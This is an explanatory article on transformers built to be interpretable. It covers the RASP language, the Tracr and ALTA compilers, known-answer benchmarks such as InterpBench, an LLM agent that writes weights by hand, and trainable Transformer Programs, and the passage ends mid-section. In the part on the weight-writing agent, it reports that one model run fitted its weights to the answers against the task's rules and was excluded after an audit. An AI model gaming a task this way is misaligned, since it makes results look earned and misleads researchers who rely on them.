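# Neural networks built to be readable: compiled and trained interpretable architectures, and why they do not carry over easily to standard transformers

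## What it means to build a network that can be read

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings are millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit its training examples. No programmer writes the procedure that the finished network follows, and printing out the weights doesn't reveal it. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure. Its most detailed branch, mechanistic interpretability, traces how a network's internal parts combine to produce its behaviour.

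Most of this research starts with a trained network. A smaller group of researchers first decides what a readable network would look like, then builds one for a task such as sorting a list, picking out the names in a sentence or closing a string in a line of code. They most often try to make transformers readable, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### The anatomy of a transformer

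A transformer language model takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and software first splits the text into them, for example the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". Each token has a row of numbers in a large table, called its embedding. The embedding also has to encode the token's position, or the model could not tell word order.

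From here on, the model mostly adds to that list, which is called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as reading the list at every position, computing something from it and adding the result back. This description goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a channel that all the layers communicate through and that does no processing of its own. The list may hold a few hundred numbers per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

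Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's position to another's, and it consists of several attention heads working side by side. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter lists: a query (roughly, what this position is looking for), a key (what a position can be found by) and a value (what it will hand over if found). The head compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, and the better the match, the higher the score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. In one line, with Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key:

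Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A further matrix converts the result back to the width of the stream. In the example, the next word should be "are", not "is", because the subject is "keys". Leaving the other words aside, suppose a head at "cabinet" gives "keys" a score of 2, "cabinet" itself a score of 1 and one "the" a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then passes on a blend, about two thirds of it from "keys". This blending is called soft attention. With hard attention, the head would take everything from "keys", which is far easier to write as a rule.

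The feed-forward part (also called the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, and passes each number on that list through a simple non-linear function. One common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers that come out are the neurons. A second matrix converts them back to the width of the stream. So a whole layer changes the stream x as follows:

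x_new = x + Attention(x) + FeedForward(x + Attention(x))

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the network has computed correctly, "are" gets a higher probability than "is".

A standard transformer, or dense model, is one trained in the usual way, with soft attention, nearly all weights nonzero, and no constraint meant to make it readable.

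### Why the weights are hard to read

Anyone who has a network's weights can check every multiplication it performs, but the network is still hard to read because single numbers inside it usually don't stand for anything in particular.

There is little reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The seventeenth number in the stream would then do a different job.

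Neurons are also hard to read, although they look more promising because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this is a city name". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in networks small enough to draw on paper, and the simplest cases can be understood with school geometry.

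Say a network has to keep track of three features, *city*, *date* and *code*, and has only two numbers to do it with. It could give *city* the first number and *date* the second, and forget about *code*. Or it could point the three features in three directions spaced evenly around a circle, like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

*city* = (1, 0)
*date* = (−0.5, 0.87)
*code* = (−0.5, −0.87)

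The network stores the features that are present by adding their arrows. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored pair by that feature's arrow, number by number, then adding the two products and applying ReLU.

| Features present | Stored pair | Readout for *city*, *date*, *code* | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *city* | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| *date* | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
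| *city* and *date* | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the scheme recovers it exactly, because the other two readouts are negative and ReLU sets them to zero. With two features present, both are read out at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and every readout is zero.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features appears independently in one input out of a hundred, two or more coincide in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000, so the network can store the third feature with very little interference. If each appears half the time, two or more coincide in half of all inputs. The trained toy networks followed this pattern. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, they stored only the two most important features when features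 were common. They stored four, in opposite pairs, when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five, as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

An outside observer who doesn't know the three arrows sees only the stored pairs. The first number changes for *city*, *date* and *code*, and the second changes for two of them, so neither number means anything alone, although the network loses very little by this arrangement. A real model has far more room for such overlap than two dimensions offer, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

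How much of this carries over to large models is less certain than its popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what generalises from their toy networks to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It also cites work showing that neurons with mixed meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Such neurons make the weights about as hard to read whether or not superposition is the cause.

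### Explaining a network afterwards, or building it to be read

Post-hoc interpretability tries to explain a trained network as it is. Much of this work looks for circuits. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that a researcher thinks produces a particular behaviour. The best-known example involves two attention heads and a repeated sequence such as A B C A B, where the sensible next token is C. An earlier head copies each token's identity into the following position, so the position of C also records that B came just before. At the second B, a later head attends to the position that records a preceding B, finds C there and raises its probability. Researchers call the pair an induction circuit.

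Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checking whether the behaviour survives. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with a small model trained on Python code, whose task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. When they froze everything at its average except the few components in their proposed circuit, the model still closed its strings correctly, so the circuit was sufficient. When they froze only the circuit, performance collapsed, so it was also necessary. Results are rarely that clear in standard models. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit usually explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance, and that many behaviours run along several redundant pathways, so removing one may change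 very little.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network actually does, beyond reproducing its outputs. In the standard example, from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a hypothetical model predicts from age and criminal record whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in Rudin's data, so a rule based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions. The rule would still be a false account of the model, which never used race.

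Rudin concluded that for serious decisions people should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Part of her argument is that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and a user generally can't tell where. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

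Interpretability by design means building or training a network so that people can read its parts directly. Barez and colleagues call interpretability a spectrum and say that current techniques of this kind make models easier to analyse without making them fully or immediately understandable.

There are two ways to build a readable network. The first is to write an algorithm and compile it into a network. A programmer writes the algorithm in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr produces weights that implement it. Nothing is learned from data, and the programmer knows the algorithm before the network exists. The second way is to constrain the architecture so that whatever the network learns has a readable form, then train it on data as usual. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts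 a transformer so tightly that the trained network converts exactly into Python code. Gao and colleagues use a looser restriction, holding most weights at zero, and still have to extract the circuits after training.

A compiled network proves that a transformer *can* carry out a given algorithm and gives researchers a test case with a known answer, but it is not evidence of what training would have produced. Training does find the solution in a constrained network, but only from among those the constraint allows.

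### Three questions to ask of the evidence

We can judge a readable network by whether it performs the task as well as a standard transformer, whether a person can understand it, and whether we can learn anything from it about a different network trained in the usual way. A method can do well on one of these and badly on the others, and it is easy to mistake success on one for evidence of another.

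Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her best example is a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes, yet predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes more than 130 inputs and is used in US courts. But her claim is strongest for structured data, where every column already means something. Raw text has no such columns, and there readability does seem to reduce performance. Gao and colleagues found that making a model of a given size sparser made it more readable but less capable, and they doubt that models of this kind will ever match frontier models. The choice of comparison also matters, because matching a small standard transformer on a sorting task is a much weaker result than matching a large one on ordinary language.

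Understanding is harder to measure. Gao and colleagues count the connections in a circuit, since a smaller circuit should be easier to follow, but they call this only a proxy. So they also interpreted three circuits by hand, which took one researcher about a working day per circuit. Barez and colleagues recommend user studies and expert evaluation, and complain that the field tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones. An exact conversion into code is faithful, because the code computes what the network computes, but there is no guarantee that anybody can follow the code.

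Rudin's race-based rule is a warning against assuming that a readable network explains a standard transformer because their outputs match. Even if both sort lists without a mistake, they may use entirely different methods. To learn about the standard network from the readable one, a researcher needs some further link between their internal workings, and such links are scarce. RASP and Tracr lead from a program to a transformer, but, as Friedman and colleagues put it, "there is no clear way to map an arbitrary Transformer to a RASP program."

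## Writing a program first and compiling it into weights

A compiler can turn a RASP program into a transformer because the work is mostly routine, but recovering a RASP program from a trained transformer is hard. The compiled network is evidence only of what a transformer's weights can express.

### A programming language with a transformer's limits

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. They wanted a transformer to be able to run any program written in it.

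Every value in RASP is a sequence as long as the input. A program starts from `tokens`, the input, and `indices`, the positions counted from zero. For the input "abc", these are [a, b, c] and [0, 1, 2]. The programmer builds new sequences from them with a few operations.

Element-wise operations treat each position separately. For example, adding 1 to `indices` gives [1, 2, 3]. In a transformer, the feed-forward layers perform these operations.

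The operation `select` determines which positions attend to which. It takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a test such as "is equal to", applies the test to every pair of positions and records each result as true or false in a square grid. The operation `aggregate` then gives each position the average of the values at the positions marked true in its row of the grid. If a row marks only one position, the average is the value at that position. A `select` followed by an `aggregate` does what one attention head does.

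The last operation, `selector_width`, counts the true values in each row. If the selector matches each letter of "hello" with every letter equal to it, including itself, the counts are [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

Unlike ordinary programming languages, RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In RASP, whether one position attends to another can also depend only on the information at those two positions, because an attention score compares one query with one key.

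A program that reverses a string takes three lines:

```
opposite = length - indices - 1
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse  = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "abc", `length` is [3, 3, 3], so `opposite` is [2, 1, 0]. The second line makes each position look for the position whose index equals its own entry in `opposite`. That gives this grid, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Position | Looks at 0 (a) | Looks at 1 (b) | Looks at 2 (c) | Receives |
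|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | b |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | a |

The grid is the attention matrix of one head. Each row contains a single 1, so this is hard attention. The output is "cba".

The program also needs the length of the string, which no single position contains, so RASP computes it with another round of attention. It marks the first position with 1 and the others with 0, which gives [1, 0, 0], and lets every position average over the whole string. Each position gets 1/3, and an element-wise operation takes the reciprocal to give 3. The reversal depends on this result, so the program needs two layers with one head each. Weiss and colleagues use RASP to count layers and heads in this way. The count is an upper limit on what a task requires, because a cleverer program might need fewer.

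Position 0 had to read from position 2, which comes later in the string. In models that generate text, a position can't read from later ones, so a programmer would have to rewrite the reversal before such a model could run it.

Sorting works similarly. For the list [30, 10, 20], the program counts how many other numbers are smaller than each number, which gives [2, 0, 1]. These counts are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, starting from 0, and a second head moves each number to its position.

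Weiss and colleagues tested whether trained transformers find the same solutions, using a task they call double histogram, in which the network must count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often. They trained a two-layer transformer to match the RASP program's attention patterns as well as its answers, and it reached 99.9% test accuracy with attention patterns much like the program's. They report that a transformer trained in the usual way only occasionally finds the RASP solution. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity Weiss and colleagues found varied from task to task, and on reversal the trained attention only partly matched the program's.

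### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues could work out from a program how many layers and heads it needs, but they still trained the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler, built at Google DeepMind, that computes the weights from the program without training.

Their main example computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

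```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", `is_x` is [1, 0, 0, 1] and the answer is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2].

Tracr first traces the program into a graph that records which variables depend on which. Here, `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`, and `is_x` depends on `tokens`. Tracr then works out every value each variable could take, which requires the user to fix the vocabulary and maximum input length in advance. The compiled model therefore handles only inputs up to that length.

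Next, Tracr translates each node of the graph into its own component and assigns the components to layers. The line that computes `is_x` is element-wise, so it becomes a feed-forward block, and the `select` and `aggregate` become an attention head. The head must come after the feed-forward block because it averages that block's output. But a transformer layer starts with attention, so the model needs two layers, and the attention slot in the first layer and the feed-forward slot in the second do nothing.

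A compiled model differs most from a trained one in its residual stream. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions and reserves them throughout the network, so the variables occupy orthogonal subspaces. A variable with separate categories, such as a letter, is one-hot encoded, with a 1 in the dimension for the current category and a 0 in the dimension for every other category. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number. The example has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr uses as many dimensions as it needs to give each one a label, instead of fitting three features into two dimensions as superposition does.

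Tracr then fills in the weights. A feed-forward block becomes a lookup table if its inputs and outputs are categories, and approximates the function piece by piece if its inputs are numerical. For an attention head, Tracr builds the query and key matrices so that a pair of positions scores 1 if the `select` test holds and 0 if it doesn't, then multiplies all scores by 100. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a selected position gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of an unselected one. In practice, the selected positions share all the attention equally, so soft attention matches the grid of trues and falses. The value and output matrices copy `is_x` from the selected positions and write its average into the dimension reserved for `frac_prevs`.

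Softmax weights always add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when a row of the grid has no trues. Tracr therefore requires a special token at the start of every input and gives it a score halfway between true and false, so that the head attends to it only when no other token is selected.

The same token makes counting simple. If a head always selects the start token along with w other positions, the start token gets an attention weight of 1/(1 + w). For an "l" in "hello", a head that selects matching letters has w = 2, so the weight is 1/3. A feed-forward block then inverts 1/3 to get 3 and subtracts 1, which gives the count of 2.

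Lindner and colleagues used Tracr to compile programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had described, after rewriting a few. Tracr doesn't accept selectors joined by "and" or "or", because attention heads have no natural equivalent. The compiled models also omit layer normalisation. Anyone can run an input through a compiled model and watch each labelled dimension change from layer to layer.

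### Compressing a compiled model

Real models don't have a spare dimension for every variable. Lindner and colleagues wanted to see what would happen to a compiled model with less room, so they squeezed its residual stream from D dimensions into a smaller number d. They froze all the compiled weights and trained a single matrix W, which translates between the large stream and the small one whenever a layer reads or writes. The training minimised two errors with equal weight:

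total error = (error in the final output) + Σ over layers (original layer output − compressed layer output)²

The second term is there because, without it, the compressed model could compute the right answers by any method.

The x-counting model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss in performance, but did worse with fewer than 6. The researchers knew what every original dimension meant, so they could see what W had done with each. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables that the task depends on mostly had their own dimensions, and the letters a, b and c, which don't affect the answer, disappeared. The position markers ended up in overlapping directions, as expected from the toy models of superposition, because only one of them is active at a time. The input dimension for the letter x and the variable `is_x`, which carry almost the same information, also came to share part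 of their space, which the toy models hadn't shown.

The result was different for sorting. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed at about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the mismatch to the variable that holds each number's target position. The compiled model stored it as a one-hot code with a dimension for every position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. The compressed model still sorted by moving tokens to target positions, but the program no longer described exactly how it worked internally.

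This happened even though only one matrix could change and the training penalised every departure from the original layers. A standard transformer has no frozen weights and no such penalty, so there is even less reason to expect it to learn the encoding that a programmer would choose.

### Networks with a known answer

Compiled models are mainly useful for testing interpretability tools. When a tool finds a circuit in a trained model, researchers have no known answer to check it against. Lindner and colleagues compare this to developing a microscope lens without a familiar object to test it on. In a compiled model, researchers know which heads and feed-forward blocks carry out the program, so they can count how many of them the tool finds and how many others it wrongly includes.

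A tool may do well on compiled models because they are unnaturally tidy. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues had already conceded much of this, writing that researchers should treat a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They added that some good methods might fail on compiled models because they rely on properties that only real models have.

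Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary-looking networks to follow a known program. Their method builds on interchange intervention training, which swaps a network's intermediate results between inputs. Suppose a program adds three numbers by first adding the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3), the intermediate sum is 3 and the program returns 6. On (4, 5, 6), the intermediate sum is 9. If we run the first input but swap in the 9 from the second, the program returns 9 + 3 = 12. The researchers assign a particular head in the network to that intermediate sum and make the same swap there. If the network doesn't return 12, training adjusts its weights. After enough swaps, the head has to carry the sum of the first two numbers, because no other content would give the right answer every time.

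This training never swaps the activity of components without an assigned job, so a spare head could do part of the computation unnoticed. Gupta and colleagues found that such components did affect the output. Their stricter version also swaps the activity of the spare components and penalises any change in the answer. They trained each main model until it gave the expected answer after both kinds of swap on every validation example.

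The resulting collection has 86 models, 85 of which follow RASP programs that Tracr had compiled. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from a dataset called TracrBench. The last model follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the name that appeared only once.

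In two comparisons, Gupta and colleagues' models resembled normally trained networks more than Tracr's did. In the example they plot, the distribution of weights is very close to that of a network trained normally on the same task, and far from that of Tracr's. They also ran a circuit-finding tool on all three kinds of model, for 11 randomly chosen tasks, and removed whatever the tool judged irrelevant. The resulting changes in accuracy were closer to those of normally trained models for their models than for Tracr's. However, when they set components to zero, instead of to an average or to values from another input, some components that were supposed to be unnecessary turned out to matter. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but add that researchers widely regard zeroing as an unreliable test.

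Knowing the correct circuits made it possible to rank the tools for finding them. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the network's components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, did not show which was better. A third method, edge attribution patching, did badly in its basic form, but an improved version did about as well as ACDC.

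I would be careful with that ranking.

Subnetwork Probing and basic edge attribution patching both rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their benchmark models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. The way they made the benchmark may therefore have contributed to these two methods' weaker results. The models are also tiny and perform one algorithm each, so a method that works on them could still fail on a language model.

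Researchers can also use known-answer models to test new measures. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a score for whether two networks use the same algorithm, without requiring anyone to identify the algorithm first. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They then used the InterpBench technique to make 100 differently built networks from each program. The score was high for networks that shared a program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and fell to 0.01 between sorting programs and those that look for duplicates. They could tell that the score was tracking the algorithm only because they already knew which algorithm each network used.

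### Algorithms that transformers can express but don't learn

In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can also find the weights that a compiler produces for an algorithm. ALTA is a newer language and compiler that follows RASP and Tracr. Its compiled transformers use the same weights in every layer, so each layer can serve as one pass through a loop, and the number of passes can depend on the input.

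ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables with rules that specify only the relevant variables. To check whether a five-letter string is on a list of 1,000 words, a lookup table of all possible strings needs 26⁵ entries, almost 12 million, while ALTA needs 1,000 rules, one per word.

The clearest experiment concerns parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. One ALTA program passes a running answer from left to right. Every position starts with its own digit, and the first position counts as finished. In each layer, a position whose left neighbour has finished combines the neighbour's answer with its own digit, giving 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and then counts as finished too. For the input 1, 0, 1:

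| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last position ends with 0, so the number of ones is even. The same procedure works for a string of any length, provided the network can run enough layers. A second program uses a single layer, in which an attention head adds up the ones and the feed-forward part looks up whether the total is even.

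Shaw and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. The compiled programs were right every time. The trained transformers handled some longer strings but failed when a string contained more ones than any string in training. The counting program would behave the same way if its table stopped at the largest total in the training data. Some of the trained networks had enough layers and the right architecture to learn the left-to-right method, but none did.

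The researchers then recorded the value of every variable at every step of the left-to-right program and trained the feed-forward weights to reproduce those steps, with the other weights compiled. This network generalised to longer strings, at least in the version of the program that refers to neighbours by relative position. Training could therefore find the algorithm when the data included the intermediate steps, but not when it included only the answers.

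Training also didn't favour the simpler program, at least as measured by number of rules. With only the rules that the training data require, the left-to-right program has 7 and the counting program has 31, yet the trained networks behaved like the counting program, which needs fewer layers. A short description is therefore not enough for training to find a program. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes that short RASP programs are functions that transformers can represent easily. The parity result doesn't refute the popular idea that training will therefore find them, since ALTA rules and lines of RASP are different measures.

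The same gap appeared on SCAN, a benchmark in which the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. A compiled ALTA program solved every example, using up to 512 layers for the longest. Shaw and colleagues then trained transformers with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers, but all generalised poorly to the difficult test sets, and adding layers made no difference.

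Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, built another compiler, which turns programs made of if-then rules into modified transformers. These transformers can in principle carry out any computation. The researchers, too, leave open how training could produce such networks.

### A language model that writes the weights

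Tracr and ALTA each compile a program written in a special language into weights. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) replaced the language and compiler with a language-model agent. The agent writes Python code that sets a transformer's weights directly, counts how many of 200 examples the network gets right, and revises the code, repeating this for 30 to 50 rounds. It may not use any kind of training, and it is instructed to prefer weights that a person can understand.

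Putting these rules in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them, so another language model audited every version. The researchers also reran the code on altered task data to see whether the weights changed. They found that one run, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, had fitted its weights to the answers, and they excluded it.

Thirteen of the 17 tasks were algorithmic, such as multiplication, sorting and rewriting dates in a standard format. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three Anthropic models tested, attempted each task twice. All 26 of its runs on the algorithmic tasks reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 hidden examples, usually by putting a textbook algorithm into the weights.

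The network for greatest common divisors is a good example. It uses the subtractive form of Euclid's algorithm. Any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference, so replacing the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. Starting from 84 and 36, the pairs are:

(84, 36) → (48, 36) → (12, 36) → (24, 12) → (12, 12) → (0, 12) → (12, 0)

The answer is 12. Each step uses a block of three ReLU neurons, p = ReLU(A − B), q = ReLU(B − A) and r = ReLU(A), and the new pair is (p + q, r − p). The network repeats the block 1,000 times, which is just enough for numbers of up to three digits, since 999 and 1 take exactly 1,000 steps to reach (1, 0).

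Opus typically had a correct model within the first tenth of its rounds and spent the rest making it smaller. Its smallest perfect models had a median of 166 parameters, compared with 41,600 for Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Haiku 5.5. But the smaller models aren't always easier to read. Its best model for greatest common divisors replaces the plain subtraction with a zigzag function that finds the distance from A to the nearest multiple of 64B, then 16B, 4B and B. Its multiplication network depends on such enormous numbers in its attention scores that it fails at ordinary numerical precision. Both models can be explained, but most people would find the earlier network's 1,000 subtractions easier to follow.

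To test readability, Mehta and colleagues had Opus describe each of its best models in at most 200 words. A fresh session of Opus then rebuilt the model from only the description and the task. All the rebuilt algorithmic models were perfectly accurate, but Opus also reached 100% in a control condition with no description, so accuracy alone says little about whether the descriptions helped. However, the rebuilt models had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times as many for the controls, so the descriptions did convey how the original networks worked. Because the reader was another copy of the model that wrote the descriptions, this result doesn't show whether a human would do as well.

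The researchers also used the method to predict brain activity. In the visual cortex, its hand-written features outperformed older interpretable models on a new dataset. They matched a trained image network in early visual areas but not in later ones.

The four language tasks were harder. Opus scored well above the baseline of always giving the most common answer on three of them, including 87.3% on sorting questions into six types. It scored below that baseline on the fourth, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. The models were also much larger, at around 190,000 parameters, and much cruder. The best one for judging whether a review is positive checks for 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses positive evidence that follows a word like "not". Opus had no known algorithm to copy for these tasks. Weiss and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2021, writing that they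 didn't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody can write one in any other programming language either.

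## Training transformers that convert into code

To compile an algorithm into a network, someone must already know the algorithm. Friedman and colleagues at Princeton University instead train a network to learn one, using an architecture in which every possible setting can be translated into Python. They call the result a Transformer Program. Its code follows the style of RASP, and each function corresponds to one part of the network. The architecture's restrictions reduce accuracy on harder tasks, and the code is often long and difficult to follow.

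### Variables with fixed addresses

The layers of a standard transformer all add their results to the same dimensions of the residual stream. A Transformer Program reserves a separate block of dimensions for each result, as Tracr does. At the start, the stream holds two variables, the token and its position. Each variable has k possible values, so its one-hot code takes up k dimensions. If k is 10, position 3 (counting from 0) becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

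An ordinary attention head can read any mixture of dimensions. Here, a head has to pick one whole variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It makes each pick with a gate, π, which has one entry for each of the m variables in the stream. One entry is 1 and the others are 0. The matrix that reads from the stream stacks a copy of the k × k identity matrix, I, for each variable, and multiplies each copy by its gate entry:

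W = [π₁I; π₂I; …; πₘI], where π₁ + π₂ + … + πₘ = 1

Multiplying the stream by W returns the chosen variable unchanged and drops the others. When the stream holds only the token and the position, the gate (1, 0) selects the token and (0, 1) selects the position.

A head never adds its output to an existing variable. It appends the output to the end of the stream as a new variable, again with k possible values. After L layers with H such heads in each, the width of the stream is

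(2 + L × H) × k

where the 2 stands for the token and the position. A network with two layers, one head per layer and k = 10 needs 40 dimensions. Three layers of eight heads with k = 8 need 208. No two variables share a dimension, so there is no superposition to untangle, but every extra head makes the stream wider.

Each variable in a Transformer Program is named after the part of the model that computed it. For example, `attn_0_3_outputs` is the output of head 3 in layer 0. The name doesn't describe what the variable contains, so the reader has to work that out from the code. A programmer who uses Tracr can choose descriptive names, such as `is_x`.

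### Matching rules and lookup tables

In place of learned scores that can take any value, each head has a matching rule. The rule is a k × k grid of zeros and ones called the predicate matrix. Its rows stand for the possible query values and its columns for the possible key values, and every row contains exactly one 1. The scores between all pairs of positions are then

S = (xW_Q) W_predicate (xW_K)ᵀ

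where x is the stream and W_Q and W_K are the gated reading matrices for the query and the key. The score is 1 if the key at one position is the value that the rule assigns to the query at the other, and 0 if not. Several query values can share a key value, but no query value can have two. That makes the rule easy to print as a short list of "if" statements. It also makes some useful rules awkward, such as "attend to every smaller number", which the RASP sorting program relies on.

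The heads use hard attention. If several positions match, the head takes the nearest. To ensure this, Friedman and colleagues multiply each score by a factor that falls with distance, from 1 for a neighbouring position to 1/N for one N positions away. If no position matches, the head copies from a special token at the start of the sequence.

A head that copies from one position can't count, so the researchers added numerical heads, which sum over all matching positions:

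output at position i = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ × variableⱼ

In the first layer, the only numerical variable is 1 at every position, so the sum is the number of matches. If the rule matches each letter with itself, both positions of "b" in "abbc" receive 1 + 1 = 2. Numerical heads in later layers can add up earlier counts. All these sums are whole numbers with a known maximum, so the number of cases is finite.

Each feed-forward block reads two variables, each with k possible values, and writes one new variable that also has k possible values. A small ordinary neural network inside the block picks the highest-scoring of the k outputs. The two inputs have only k² possible combinations, so after training, the researchers run every combination through the block and print the results as a lookup table, with 64 entries if k is 8. Readers can then consult the table instead of interpreting the network's weights.

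In the last step, a linear classifier chooses the answer. Every variable adds to or subtracts from the score of each possible answer, using learned weights that can be any real number. The Python program therefore comes with a table of weights, and the code alone doesn't determine the output. In a conference talk, Friedman and colleagues described the whole model as a "discrete feature extractor" followed by a "continuous feature classifier".

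### A program with two heads

The smallest Transformer Program in the paper completes patterns such as a1b2b2a. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The network should output the number that followed that letter earlier, which here is 1, or a marker for "unknown" if the letter is new. The network has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward blocks. No position can read from later ones.

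Training gave the first head the position as both its query and its key, and the token as its value. In the code that Friedman and colleagues print, position 2 looks for position 1, position 3 looks for position 2, and so on. The head therefore records the previous token at each position:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
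| First head's output | – | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The second head uses the token as its query and the first head's output as its key. Its rule pairs a with a, b with b, and so on. At position 7 the token is a, so the head attends to position 2, the only position where the first head's output is a, and copies the token there, which is 1. For an input like d2c4a2b, the first head doesn't output b at any position, so the second head attends to the start token by default, which the classifier can translate into "unknown".

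The network got every example in a held-out test set right. It had learned the induction circuit known from standard transformers, and researchers could read the circuit from the printed rules. The code also contains a mistake, since the rule for position 9 makes it attend to position 0 instead of position 8. This is harmless because position 9 is the last position in the longest sequences, so no later position uses the first head's output there.

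### Training a network whose choices are all or nothing

Gradient descent improves a network by changing its weights a little at a time, so it can't adjust a gate that must be either 0 or 1. Trying every combination isn't practical either, because even the first head of the tiny network above has 2³ possible gate settings and 10¹⁰ possible matching rules.

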